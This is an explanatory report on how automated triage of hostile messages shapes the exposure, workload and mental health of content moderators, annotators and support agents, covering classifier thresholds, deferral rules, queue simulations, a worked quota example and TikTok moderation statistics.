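# Automated triage of hostile messages and the welfare of human moderators

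## Who reads hostile messages and how the work can harm them

Social media platforms, online shops, banks and AI companies receive more text, speech and images from the public than their staff could review, and some of it is hostile. A hostile message is text, voice or other content that insults, threatens or harasses the person who reads it or someone else. Companies sort this material with software that handles some items automatically, passes others to a person and sets the order in which the person sees them. This sorting is called triage, after the emergency medicine practice of deciding which patients a doctor sees first.

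People still read the messages that the software passes on, and others read hostile material to train it. The toll on these readers is one reason companies turned to automation, as Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues (2024) note in *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation*, a case report from a Barcelona hospital on a moderator who fell ill from the work. A separate question is whether the remaining readers see less harmful material and are healthier when software takes over part of the work. The hopeful answer is that nobody has to look at the threats and execution videos that software removes, so exposure falls and health improves. The sceptical answer, which the union federation UNI Global Union gives in *The People Behind the Screens*, is that software takes the easy cases and leaves people with the complicated ones, which are more of a strain.

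Seeing less harmful material does not always make moderators healthier. A moderator who sees half as many killings may be no better off if the employer doubles the quota for everything else. In *I've Seen Enough*, a study of moderators' mental health, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) argue that workload, team support and management often affect the risk more than the amount of exposure, which is the only one of these factors that triage changes directly.

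### Moderators, annotators and support agents

Content moderators judge whether users' posts break a platform's rules. The posts reach them through user complaints or automated detection. A decision takes roughly 10 to 30 seconds, according to Spence and DeMarco's *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (2025), and a moderator may make thousands in a shift. Much of the material is banal, such as spam. Some moderators are paid, and others are volunteers who look after a forum on Reddit, a channel on the streaming site Twitch or a server on Mastodon, a network of independently run communities. Mastodon and similar services now have about one moderator for every 3,500 users, according to IFTAS's *The 2025 Social Web Trust & Safety Report Is Here* (2026), and the ratio has been getting worse.

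Data annotators label the examples used to train or test AI systems. Most annotation has nothing to do with abuse. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report from Germany's state-owned development agency, GIZ, describes people who outline objects for self-driving cars, transcribe speech or label the sentiment of sentences. But a filter meant to catch threats has to learn from labelled threats, which annotators have to read.

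The third occupation is customer support, where agents answer customers by phone, chat or email. Hostile messages reach them mixed in with requests about refunds and lost passwords, and agents usually have to reply. Their job therefore differs from content review work, which *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (Gonzalez and Matias, 2024) describes as repeatedly meeting potentially harmful material and having to classify it without being able to intervene in the situation behind it. Paid moderators mostly do content review work, and so do the annotators who label harmful material for filters.

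One person may do all three jobs. Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, worked with the African Content Moderators Union, whose members told them that some firms describe their business simply as call centre services. Staff at these firms may be hired as "customer service representatives" and then annotate, moderate and handle customers at the same time. Of the 78 moderators who filled in the study's questionnaire, 18 also labelled data. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, 89 of the 160 moderators had moved into the job from customer support.

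Nobody knows how many people do this work. According to EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety and health at work, labour force surveys have no occupational code for it and platforms are reluctant to disclose headcounts. *Invisible workers, hidden dangers*, by Spence, DeMarco and Martellozzo, cites an estimate of over 100,000 paid moderators worldwide. Gonzalez and Matias refer to hundreds of thousands, but they also count people who review material for AI systems.

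### Why the work goes to outsourcing firms

Companies such as Meta and TikTok generally pay intermediaries to supply their moderators instead of hiring them directly, The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) reports. Paul Barrett observed in a report for NYU's Stern business school that these outsourcing firms are often the kind of company that runs customer-service call centres and back-office billing. UNI Global Union names Accenture, Concentrix, Telus Digital and Teleperformance among them. Concentrix employs about 450,000 people and Teleperformance about 490,000, but those totals cover all their services and are a poor guide to how many employees moderate.

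The outsourcing firm formally employs and pays the moderators, while the platform largely determines the review policies, training, software and performance targets. The company that decides what the triage software sends to a moderator is therefore usually not the one responsible for the moderator's health.

Among platforms' reasons for using contractors, the law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Emerging Market Trend* (2023), puts cost savings first. It adds that contractors typically have more experience of the work than a team the platform would have to recruit and train. Cost also largely explains where the work is done. GIZ reports that hourly rates during the development of ChatGPT were about $15 for contractors in the United States and under $2 for workers in Kenya who did similar tasks for the same company.

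Moderation work goes to Kenya, India, the Philippines and Colombia for reasons beyond low wages, which many countries have. India already had a large outsourcing industry, widespread English and more graduates than its labour market could absorb. The Philippines had call centres and, through its colonial history, close linguistic ties to the United States. Pidoux and colleagues note the same colonial pattern in French companies' use of Madagascar. They add that Kenya's government has courted the industry as a remedy for youth unemployment. GIZ also lists weak labour regulation among the attractions. In Colombia, thousands of people moderate for TikTok through a contractor, according to EU-OSHA.

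Barrett also lists European sites, in Ireland, Portugal, Spain, Germany and Latvia. A platform needs people who read each language it carries, and UNI Global Union found that firms often recruit them from neighbouring countries. Some of these migrants depend on their employer for a work permit, which makes it harder to quit a job that is making them ill.

Many annotators work under supervisors in the offices of outsourcing firms. Others find tasks on online marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Appen, which treat them as independent contractors and pay by the task. Technology companies also keep small internal teams of annotators for sensitive material.

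Pidoux and colleagues asked workers about pay and contracts. Of the 58 who answered on pay, 42 earned $500 a month or less, compared with a Kenyan average of $590. Of the 63 who answered on contracts, two thirds had one for a year or less and seven had none. The sample is small, and it is skewed because 67 of the 81 respondents were out of work at the time and the union circulated the questionnaire through its own network. Much of what outsiders know about these workplaces also comes from labour organisations. *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), for example, is based on interviews by the labour rights group Equidem with 113 workers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines. Companies do their own research on moderators, but Spence and DeMarco observe that much of it is not shared outside the company.

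Secrecy also affects the workers more directly. Kleshcheva (2026), in *How AI is already reshaping working conditions*, describes recruits in rural India, many of them women, who answer advertisements for work from home without knowing what they will have to look at. Many then sign non-disclosure agreements that forbid them to discuss the work even with their families, which cuts them off from ordinary support.

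### Abuse aimed at the reader, and material about other people

A phone agent who is cursed at by a caller for ten minutes and a moderator who watches footage of a stranger being beaten are both exposed to hostility, but their experiences have little else in common.

Customer service agents are the targets of the hostile messages they read. Researchers call this abuse customer verbal aggression, and *Emotional Labour and Work-Family Conflict*, a study of service workers, defines it by examples such as yelling, insulting and cursing. Part of the strain comes from job rules that forbid agents to show the feelings customers provoke. The study cites a European survey in which 11% of workers had suffered verbal abuse in the previous month, although that figure includes abuse from bosses and colleagues.

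Volunteer moderators are targets too. They belong to the communities they police and deal with members in real time, and a member whose post they delete knows who did it. Harassment of volunteers is common in the studies Spence and DeMarco review. Commercial moderators seldom have this problem, since the people whose posts they judge probably do not know they exist.

Moderators, like the annotators who label harmful material, see large amounts of other people's suffering and hatred. Spence, DeMarco and Martellozzo compare them with police officers who investigate child abuse online. By a conservative estimate, such an officer sees 25,000 disturbing images in a working year. A moderator may go through hundreds of videos a day, many of them harmless. Officers hear how cases turn out and can often transfer to another department, whereas moderators frequently never learn what happened after they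 reported something to the authorities, and many have no other post to move to.

The two kinds of exposure sometimes overlap. When a moderator spends the day reading slurs against a group they belong to, the material is arguably personal even though it is addressed to someone else. Emergency call handlers regularly get both kinds, because they listen to other people's disasters and some callers abuse them. *Exploring the psychological health of emergency dispatch centre operatives* summarises a survey of 48 such workers in which about 7% of calls were abusive. Those who reported more abusive calls also reported more exhaustion and anxiety, though not more depression. The sample was small and the results were not adjusted for age or sex, so this is only weak evidence about what abuse adds to an already distressing job.

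It is unclear which kind is worse. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, half of the moderators who had come from customer support thought the move had improved their wellbeing. This is only weak evidence that direct abuse is worse, because the survey covered a single company that moderates for the entertainment industry, and the most common answer was that distressing content turned up less than once a month. Moderators of a large social network might have answered differently. The two jobs may also have differed in pay or hours, which the question did not account for.

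### Post-traumatic stress, secondary traumatic stress and burnout

American clinicians diagnose post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) using the criteria in the fifth edition of the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM-5), which the American Psychiatric Association published in 2013. SAMHSA's *DSM-5 Diagnostic Criteria for PTSD* (2014) reprints them in full. The patient must have had a qualifying exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence, followed by at least one symptom of intrusion, such as unwanted memories or nightmares, and persistent avoidance of reminders. The criteria also require at least two lasting negative changes in mood or thinking, and at least two signs of heightened arousal, such as poor sleep or being constantly on guard. These symptoms must last more than a month and cause real distress or impairment. Most people who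 go through a potentially traumatic event do not develop PTSD. Gauthier and colleagues cite a figure of 4% for those who do, though about a quarter of the moderators they surveyed scored in the range for probable PTSD.

Criterion A4 of the manual counts "repeated or extreme exposure to aversive details" of traumatic events as qualifying exposure. Its examples are first responders who collect human remains and police officers who repeatedly hear the details of child abuse. A note excludes exposure through electronic media, television, films or pictures "unless this exposure is work related". Epocrates' *DSM-5-TR Diagnostic Criteria for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* (2024) shows that the current revision keeps this exception. A moderator who reviews a beheading video for a wage can therefore get the diagnosis, if the exposure was repeated or extreme and the symptoms follow, but someone who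 comes across the same video at home cannot get it on that basis. The criteria do not specify whether volunteer moderation counts as work.

The rule allows moderators to be diagnosed with PTSD, but the first condition still limits who qualifies. Insults involve no death, injury or sexual violence, so a support agent can endure years of them without meeting the definition, though a death threat might qualify. Other mental health conditions are more relevant to most hostile text, and a study that measures only PTSD will miss them.

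Secondary traumatic stress is a set of trauma symptoms caused by exposure to other people's suffering. The symptoms closely resemble those of PTSD, including intrusive thoughts and constant alertness. Psychologists first described it in people who help survivors, such as social workers. Vicarious trauma is a related condition that also includes a lasting change in how people see themselves and the world, leaving them less trusting and more fearful. Researchers often use the two terms interchangeably.

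Burnout, which can develop without trauma, consists of emotional exhaustion, cynicism and a reduced sense of accomplishment. *The impact of emotional labor on turnover intention* traces the idea to research on service occupations. Studies of customer abuse measure burnout more often than any other condition. *The Role of Job Demands–Resources (JDR)* cites a survey of 198 call centre employees in which more frequent and more stressful aggression from customers was associated with more burnout. A moderator can have both burnout and secondary traumatic stress, a combination some writers call compassion fatigue.

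### How far the research applies to hostile text

Most research on moderators starts from graphic images and video. Gauthier and colleagues include text and audio in their definition of a moderator, but they base their account of the danger on depictions of sexual abuse, torture and terrorism. However, in Spence and DeMarco's sample, 76.9% had seen hate speech and 34.4% had seen child sexual abuse material. Gonzalez and Matias report that hate speech is the most common content social media moderators have to review. They mention research linking hate speech to intrusive thoughts and excessive alertness, and say that nobody has yet established whether the harm varies with the type of content.

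Findings about graphic video therefore apply only partly to hostile text. The pace, quotas and isolation are much the same for both, but a written threat contains no image that could return as an intrusive memory, unless the reader imagines one. Research on moderators who read about strangers is also of little help in understanding the effects on an agent who is personally insulted.

The Secondary Traumatic Stress Scale, a standard 17-item questionnaire, was designed for clinicians with traumatised clients, on the assumption that workers can choose their cases, which many moderators cannot. Gonzalez and Matias found studies validating it in three languages and five countries, compared with 23 languages and 32 countries for the Maslach Burnout Inventory, the most common burnout questionnaire. They see serious gaps in validation in the regions where moderation work is concentrated, so a trauma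 score from Nairobi or Manila is harder to interpret than the same score from the population the scale was designed for.

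## How a triage system decides what reaches a person

Triage starts with the decisions that need no judgement. When someone uploads an image, a platform usually compares it with a list of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of illegal images that police or child protection organisations have already identified. Software computes each hash from the picture's appearance, so a resized or recompressed copy still matches. The platform can remove the copy without anyone looking at it again. Hashes cannot recognise a new picture, though, and they are little use against hostile text, because the next person to send a threat will word it differently.

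Anything without a match goes to a classifier, which scores how likely it is to break a rule. *CoPE* (2025), a paper on a small language model for labelling content, explains that automated moderation has to run on every item. A platform must therefore either use a fast model, which limits accuracy, or run a slower one after the post has gone up, when it may already have done harm. Platforms also earn very little per post, so they can't spend much on checking each one, and moderation teams rarely get priority for computing hardware. As a result, the score that decides what a moderator sees is often less accurate than current technology allows.

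The platform removes items that score above an upper threshold, leaves up those that score below a lower one, and sends the rest to moderators. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes this as existing practice. TikTok's *Our approach to content moderation* describes a similar system, in which software removes a video automatically when confidence is high, mostly in clear-cut categories such as nudity, and passes other suspected violations to staff. At Meta, people review posts with unclear sentiment, complex language or imagery that depends on context.

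How well this works depends on how cleanly the scores separate hostile items from harmless ones, and they do this badly for hate speech. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) asked trained native speakers to label 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, then ran classifiers on them. No threshold gave both high precision (most flagged tweets are hateful) and high recall (the classifier flags most hateful tweets). GPT-5.1, a language model that newer ones have since replaced, had the same problem.

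The classifiers were much better at ranking. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. Only 0.29% of all tweets were hateful, so a moderator who read only that top 3.2% would find hate in roughly one tweet in 22, compared with one in 345 on the whole platform. This is a rough calculation because both percentages are averages over eight languages. Of the tweets in the top 0.5%, 38% were offensive but not hateful, meaning that they were profane or aggressive without attacking a protected group. The platform counts these as false alarms, but a moderator may not notice much difference between them and hateful tweets.

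The average score of the items in the middle band is an estimate of the share that are hostile, provided the classifier is well calibrated, so that, for example, 70% of the items with a score of 0.7 are hostile. If the band averages 0.5, half of its items are hostile, however rare hostility is on the platform.

### Reports, appeals and quality checks

Items also reach moderators by routes that bypass the two thresholds, the most familiar being user reports. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes Facebook's software for simulating its review queues, in which each report or classifier flag creates a "job". Two users who report the same post at different times create two jobs, and a report about a whole page may turn into separate jobs for the individual posts on it. Unless the software merges the duplicates, several moderators may end up reading the same threat. Facebook's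 *How We Review Content* (2020) says that automation helps it act on identical reports together.

Facebook's system can pause the job for a video that needs watching at intervals and reopen it later, so some videos reach moderators more than once. TikTok may also send a video to staff simply because many people are viewing it.

Appeals expose moderators to a disproportionate amount of hostile material because they concern posts that scored above the upper threshold. A user whose post the software removed can ask for a person to review it, and that person then reads the kind of post that automatic removal was meant to keep from moderators. At the other end of the scale, user reports catch some of the hostile posts that the software approved.

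Platforms also send people a sample of what the software has flagged, to check whether the classifier is still accurate. Makhijani and colleagues used simulations to study how large the sample should be, and found that a larger one leaves fewer errors about violating content but takes more of the moderators' time. Some of these checks require several people to read the same item. Tonneau and colleagues recommend multiple independent reviews to reduce human error, which is sensible for accuracy but exposes more moderators to each hostile post.

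### How platforms order the queue

Facebook said in 2020 that it now ranked reported content for review by how fast it was spreading, how severe the harm was and how likely it was to break the rules, instead of simply reviewing it in chronological order. Before this ranking, software routes each item to moderators with the right language and subject expertise, according to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*. Each of Facebook's queues holds similar jobs, such as suspected hate speech from one region, so a moderator assigned to that queue reviews suspected hate speech all day.

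Makhijani and colleagues describe the ranking as a formula that engineers can change. To speed up the most urgent cases, one version added two terms:

priority = probability of escalation + α × a term that grows with waiting time

When α is small, urgent jobs move ahead and ordinary ones may miss their deadline. Raising α reduces the number of missed deadlines but makes urgent jobs wait longer. Another version multiplied a post's expected views by a weight for sensitive topics such as health.

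The aim was to get the most "review value" from a fixed number of moderator hours, where value rises with severity and predicted views and falls with the time a review takes. The paper also warns against spending too much reviewer time on benign content. This makes sense for users, who want harmful posts removed quickly, but reviewing harmless posts also gives moderators time away from harmful ones. A queue that is efficient by this measure will therefore tend to contain a high share of hostile messages.

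Ranking by uncertainty puts items with scores near 0.5 first, because human judgement adds most to those decisions. An item with a score of 0.95 is very likely hostile, and a moderator's opinion would seldom change the outcome. A platform that ranks by uncertainty will therefore send its moderators more harmless posts than one that ranks by likelihood of harm, and the posts will probably be harder to judge.

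### Setting thresholds when moderators are few

Research on "learning to defer" covers when software should decide for itself and when it should hand over to a person. The survey *AI, Meet Human* (2024) describes the basic version, in which each item carries one penalty if the machine decides it and another if a person does. The system learns from examples of human decisions to choose the option with the lower penalty.

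Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, apply the idea to moderation by language model. The model answers yes, no or "inconclusive", with separate inconclusive answers for missing evidence and for cases the policy does not cover. A second, much simpler model uses these answers, their probabilities and the language model's stated confidence to estimate how likely the answer is to be correct. If the estimate is below a threshold, the item goes to a person. On a set of English texts, with the older model gpt-4o-mini, this method sent 16% of items to people, compared with 37% under the best existing method, and total cost fell by 71%. On short videos the savings were smaller, and for some models there were none.

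Bachar and colleagues calculated the cost of a review as the moderator's time multiplied by the hourly wage, and the cost of an error as the business lost when customers leave. They set the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of an error. Under this calculation, a beheading video and a dull advertisement cost the same to review if they take the same amount of time. Adding a charge for items that are likely to be distressing would make the system send fewer of them to people, but it would also lead to more mistakes on those posts, where mistakes may be worst.

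The basic version also assumes that a moderator is always available. In Lykouris and Weng's model, the number of moderators on duty varies, and posts that the software defers may do harm while they wait in a queue. They see two faults in fixed thresholds. First, a post in the middle band may belong to a type whose harmfulness varies little, so reviewing it adds less than reviewing a post of a more variable type outside the band. Second, thresholds that work when few posts arrive produce a backlog when posts surge or fewer moderators are on duty.

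Their alternative starts with the loss that the platform should expect if the software makes the better of its two choices, keeping or removing the post. Call this loss r for each period that the post would be seen, and call the number of periods ℓ. The post goes to a person only if

β × r × ℓ ≥ Q

where Q is the number of similar posts already waiting and β is a weight. If the left side comes to 40, the software defers such a post as long as no more than 40 others are in the queue, and otherwise decides alone. Lykouris and Weng simulated 500,000 periods in which review capacity repeatedly fell from nine units to two. Their rule stayed close to the benchmark throughout, while five rules that ignored the backlog did much worse.

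Under this rule, whether a post reaches a moderator depends on both the post and how busy the system is. The order of review also changes with the load, because the next post comes from the type with the longest queue, adjusted for how quickly people can review that type. During a surge of threats, the next post would probably be a threat.

The software also learns only from posts that people have reviewed. In another of Lykouris and Weng's simulations, a simpler learning rule never sent any posts of one type to a person, because the queue for the other type was always longer. As a result, it never learned to classify the first type, 95% of which was harmful. Their solution is a separate queue, with room for one post at a time, for posts that moderators have to read mainly so the software can learn from them. TikTok presents this kind of review as a benefit to moderators, since better models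 reduce the volume of potentially distressing videos they view.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out the best threshold for a similar problem. The system defers an answer if the model's accuracy at that level of confidence is below

1 − (marginal cost of deferral ÷ cost of an error)

The algorithm accounts for how long one more item would delay everything after it, and this delay can be large. In the simplest case, where experts finish at most one item per period, the total wait for a backlog of b items is proportional to b(b + 1), so a backlog of 20 creates almost four times as much waiting as a backlog of 10. The algorithm also treats the model as unreliable until expert answers show otherwise, because a model that looked good too early would stop getting the reviews that could expose its errors. If a platform did the same, moderators would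 get extra work whenever it introduced a new classifier. However, Saketos and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and medical questions, with simulated experts who were always right and never tired.

### A worked example

A hypothetical platform receives 60,000 items a day, of which 20,000 are hostile, and has 100 moderators who together read every item. On average, each moderator reads 600 items a day, 200 of them hostile.

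The platform then introduces triage. The software removes 14,000 hostile items and approves 36,000 others, including 1,000 hostile ones that it missed. This leaves 10,000 items for people, half of them hostile. The moderators as a group now see 5,000 hostile items a day instead of 20,000, a fall of 75%.

If all 100 moderators stay, each sees 100 items a day, of which 50 are hostile, down from 200 before the triage. But the platform may decide that each moderator can still handle 600 items a day. It then needs only about 17 moderators, and each sees about 300 hostile items a day, 50% more than before the triage.

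The number of moderators drops out of the calculation once there is a fixed quota. If V items reach people and each person handles Q of them, the platform needs V ÷ Q moderators. Divide the H hostile items among them and each gets H × Q ÷ V. Since H ÷ V is the hostile share, the rule is:

hostile items per person = quota × hostile share

Each moderator's exposure depends on their quota and the share of messages they review that are hostile, not on total exposure across all moderators. Triage could remove 99% of all hostile material, and the remaining moderators would still see more of it if their quota stayed the same and the hostile share rose.

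This also means that the two thresholds have opposite effects on the people who remain. Suppose the software improves enough to approve another 3,000 harmless items, or to remove another 3,000 hostile ones. Either change takes the same amount of work away from people and, at a quota of 600, reduces the team to about 12.

| | Items for people | Hostile items | Hostile share | Hostile items per person |
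|---|---|---|---|---|
| No triage | 60,000 | 20,000 | 33% | 200 |
| Triage | 10,000 | 5,000 | 50% | 300 |
| Triage, 3,000 more harmless items approved | 7,000 | 5,000 | 71% | 429 |
| Triage, 3,000 more hostile items removed | 7,000 | 2,000 | 29% | 171 |

Filtering harmless posts out of the queue helps overworked moderators if their employer lets them review fewer posts. Under a fixed quota, they review more hostile posts in place of the harmless ones.

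The break-even point in the original example is 25 moderators, who would each handle 400 items and see 200 hostile ones, the same number as before triage. With 50 moderators, each would see 100 hostile items. Exposure per person falls only if the employer cuts staff by a smaller proportion than triage cuts total hostile exposure, which here means by less than 75%.

The other routes to a moderator increase exposure. If users report half of the 1,000 hostile items that the software approved, the queue grows to 10,500 items, of which 5,500 are hostile, and a moderator with a quota of 600 sees 314 hostile items. If the platform has three people read every item in the original middle band, the 5,000 hostile items are viewed 15,000 times, and total exposure falls by 25% instead of 75%.

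The rule counts items but doesn't account for how bad they are. If automatic removal takes the most graphic posts and leaves borderline insults, 300 items after triage may be easier to bear than 200 before it. The borderline items may also each take longer to judge than clear cases, which would make a quota of 600 harder to meet. The next section covers what has happened to staffing and quotas on real platforms.

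### The Reddit queue simulation

A daily total leaves out how the hostile items are spread over the day. *Modeling the Modqueue* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2024) examines this by simulating the queue where Reddit's volunteer moderators find reported posts. It measures wellbeing by the number of toxic reports a moderator sees and by the longest toxic run, which is the longest series of toxic reports a moderator sees without a harmless one in between.

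The simulated queue held 100 reports that each took five time steps to review, and the researchers made each one toxic or harmless at random. Teams of two to ten moderators all saw the same list in the same order. A free moderator took the first unfinished report with a probability of 60% and otherwise the second. Two moderators could work on the same report, and when one finished it, the other's work was wasted.

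This wasted effort was a major source of exposure. In a team of ten, each moderator opened about 60 reports on average but completed only 10. The proportions were nearly the same for toxic reports, so each moderator saw roughly 30 of the 50, whereas an even split would have given each person five. Adding volunteers to share the burden would have helped much less than one might expect.

Giving every moderator a different random order cut these collisions by 61%. A visual marker on reports that someone else was already reviewing eliminated them, provided that everyone always obeyed it. Reddit has since added indicators that show when other moderators are active in the queue, though it is unclear whether they detect moderators using the old version of the site.

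The longest run of toxic reports averaged 5.29 at the start, about the same as the longest run of heads expected in 60 coin tosses. Random orders and the marker reduced it to around three in the best cases, but in teams of two to four it stayed between four and five whatever the researchers did.

They then tried alternating toxic and harmless reports in the list. This worked well when combined with random orders, but it lengthened the runs of toxic reports when everyone used the same list or when moderators reliably avoided each other's reports. A moderator who skips a report because a colleague has it may be skipping the harmless one that would have broken the run. In an extreme case, if two people work at the same speed and always take the next free report from an alternating list, one gets every toxic report and the other gets none. The system therefore has to alternate the reports each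 person receives, which alternating the shared list does not guarantee.

Bajpai and Chandrasekharan stress that their simulation is simplified. No new reports arrive, nobody takes a break, all moderators find the same things toxic, and the time steps do not correspond to minutes. The simulation also distributes toxic comments at random, which is probably too optimistic because real arguments produce many bad comments in one thread. In the researchers' later survey of 110 Reddit moderators, *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2025), one moderator advised newcomers to deal with clumps of reports first, while others prioritized urgent or high-risk items. These are reasonable ways to protect a community, but they would expose moderators to longer runs of toxic comments.

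The two measures can also move in different directions. In the worked example, a moderator who sees 600 items in random order, a third of them hostile, can expect a longest run of five or six hostile items. After triage with no job cuts, the same moderator sees 100 items, half of them hostile. The hostile count falls from 200 to 50, but the longest run is still about six. With job cuts and a quota of 600 items, the longest run rises to eight or nine.

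### What a cap costs in delay

A platform could cap either measure. To cap the count, the software would tally the items each moderator has judged hostile and, once that person reaches the limit, give them only low-scoring items for the rest of the day. This would work even if the classifier misjudged items in the middle band, because the tally uses the moderators' own decisions. The classifier only has to find some items that are very probably harmless.

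Somebody still has to review the hostile items. If each person on the team of 17 reviews at most 200 a day, the team can review 3,400, but 5,000 arrive. The other 1,600 go into a backlog each day, even though the team has time to spare. After five days the backlog is 8,000 items, more than two days' work. The wait grows every day unless the platform hires more people or lets the software decide the surplus and accepts its errors.

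With 25 moderators, the cap exactly matches the average number of hostile items, but this is still not enough because arrivals vary from hour to hour and a team with no slack cannot catch up. Makhijani and colleagues simulated moving one queue to a review centre in Texas, which left its moderators busy 99.6% of the time instead of 96.4%. The average time to finish a job rose from 189 seconds to 1,343. A cap on exposure adds a second capacity that can run out, so it needs some slack too.

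Moving items between moderators causes less delay. If one person's queue is full of hate speech and another's is full of spam, mixing the two will even out the number of hostile items each person sees without slowing the work as a whole, provided that both people have the language and training for both. Under one allocation method in Facebook's simulator, a moderator who asks for a new job has a 60% chance of getting it from one group of queues and a 40% chance of getting it from another. Makhijani and colleagues used this method to balance priorities between queues, but a platform could also use it to mix hostile and harmless material. Mixing would not change the average number of hostile items per person, which depends only on how many there are and how many people share them.

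A limit on how many hostile items a moderator sees in a row works by putting harmless items between them, so people wait longer for hostile posts to come down. If one moderator has ten hostile and ten harmless items that take 30 seconds each, and the hostile ones come first, the last is removed after 5 minutes and the average hostile post stays up for 2 minutes 45 seconds. If the two kinds alternate, starting with a hostile item, those times rise to 9 minutes 30 seconds and 5 minutes. That delay may be acceptable for insults, but not for a suicide threat or a live video of an attack. Any such limit would therefore need an exemption for the most urgent items, which are often among the most distressing.

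Breaking up runs of hostile items also requires enough harmless ones. When half the queue is hostile, the two kinds can alternate perfectly. At the 71% in the third row of the table, there are five hostile items for every two harmless ones, so some runs of three are unavoidable. The platform could put approved posts back into the queue as spacers, but it would be paying people to read posts that need no review. Breaks also interrupt runs. *HateBuffer* (2025), a study of software that alters hateful text, cites a standard recommendation of a seven-and-a-half-minute break after 50 minutes of review. At 30 seconds an item, a moderator would read 100 items between breaks, so this does little to prevent short runs.

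A more ambitious approach builds the limit into the deferral rule. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) trained a system that accounts for how many items a person has already handled that day. They assumed that people improve at first as they warm up and then make more and more mistakes as they tire, and the system sends people difficult cases while they are fresh. It also sets upper and lower limits on the person's workload. On four sets of images, it was more accurate than methods that did not account for fatigue.

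Zhang and colleagues simulated the fatigue, and their aim was accuracy, not health. Their method counted every item equally toward a person's workload. A moderation system could count a violent threat for more than a piece of spam, so that the limit applied to exposure to hostile content. But the limit in their method holds only on average over many sessions, so a moderator could go well over it on a bad day. To protect individuals, the limit would have to hold for each person on every shift, which would leave the system less freedom to send hard cases to people during a surge.

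## What automation has done to moderators' exposure, workload and jobs

TikTok says its moderators see far fewer graphic videos than they used to, because software now catches most of them. Its regular reports count the videos it removes and how many of those software removed, not how many graphic videos moderators see. In December 2024, TikTok (2024) put the automated share of removals at over 80%. It reported over 85% in August 2025, when it announced job cuts in London, and 97.4% for the second quarter of 2026, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026).

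The automated share alone does not show how much work is left for people, because the total number of removals changes too. TikTok publishes quarterly totals, which local news outlets reprint. The 2025 figures appear in Pulse Kenya's *TikTok removes over 500,000 videos in Kenya for guideline violations* (2025) for the second quarter, Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report* for the third, and Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* for the fourth. Subtracting the automated removals from each total leaves the removals that a moderator presumably decided on.

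| Quarter | Videos removed | Automated | Automated share | Left to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 189 million | 163.9 million | 87% | 25 million |
| Q3 2025 | 204.5 million | 186.6 million | 91% | 17.9 million |
| Q4 2025 | 175.3 million | 152.6 million | 87% | 22.7 million |
| Q2 2026 | 188.3 million | 183.4 million | 97.4% | 4.9 million |

The number of videos removed by TikTok's human moderators fell by about 80% in a year, while total removals barely changed. The fall was not steady, and in the last quarter of 2025 moderators removed about 25% more videos than in the previous quarter, although TikTok removed fewer overall.

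The 2026 figure may also measure something slightly different. The late 2025 figures cover videos that software detected and took down, whereas allAfrica reports that software "detected" 97.4% of violations. If moderators confirmed some of those detections before the videos came down, they handled more than 4.9 million videos. The rise of ten percentage points in two quarters could reflect better software, a change of definition or both.

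### Most of what moderators watch stays up

Removals are only a small part of a moderator's day. Gatchalian (2025), in *How TikTok balances AI, human moderation to protect users*, reports that 1.6 million videos a day were flagged for breaking TikTok's rules and that software removed 85% of them. That rate comes to about 147 million videos a quarter, which matches the number TikTok removed in the third quarter of 2024. "Flagged" therefore almost certainly meant "removed", and people made the remaining 240,000 removals a day.

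In a filing to California's attorney general covering the end of 2023, TikTok reported more than 40,000 trust and safety staff. Removals therefore average about six a day per staff member, or 30 if only a fifth of them review videos. Moderators typically review hundreds of items a day, so most of what they watch must stay up, perhaps with some lesser restriction, and is not counted in the removal figures.

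The table also omits appeals. TikTok reinstated about 6.3 million videos after successful appeals in the second quarter of 2026, more than the 4.9 million removals made by people. If people decide these appeals, moderators may now spend more time undoing wrong removals than making correct ones. Most of the reinstated videos are presumably harmless, so reviewing them adds more to moderators' workload than to their exposure. The total excludes failed appeals, which would include the worst material.

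### The 60% fall in graphic videos

In August 2025 TikTok said that the number of disturbing videos staff viewed had fallen 60% since it introduced AI systems, White reported for the news service Sharecast. *AI is replacing online moderators, but it's bad at the job*, a Bloomberg article reprinted in The Star, is closer to TikTok's own words. It reports that moderators *removed* 60% fewer videos under the policy on shocking and graphic content, because "our moderation technologies took on more of these potentially distressing videos".

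Moderators may watch graphic videos without removing them, because TikTok allows some graphic footage. TikTok's *Follow-ups from 25 February oral evidence session* (2025), a letter to a UK parliamentary committee, lists material that the company may keep out of its main feed or restrict to adults instead of deleting. One example is distressing footage of public interest, such as the aftermath of a bombing. If the 60% counts removals, it leaves out videos that moderators watched and restricted, so it could overstate how much their exposure has fallen.

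The period this figure covers is also unclear. TikTok has used automated moderation for years, so "since AI systems were introduced" gives no usable starting date. Later in 2025, the company claimed a 76% drop in moderators' exposure to graphic content "over the past year", according to Pulse Kenya. If both figures had the same baseline, the number of graphic videos reaching moderators would have fallen by another 40% between the two statements. The figures more likely cover different periods or measure different things.

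Both figures appear to be totals for the whole workforce, so the effect on each person depends on how many moderators TikTok cut. If it had cut a quarter of them, for example, each remaining moderator would have removed about 47% fewer graphic videos. The known job cuts are far smaller than 60% of a workforce in the tens of thousands, so the average moderator probably saw less graphic video, if the count is accurate and includes everyone.

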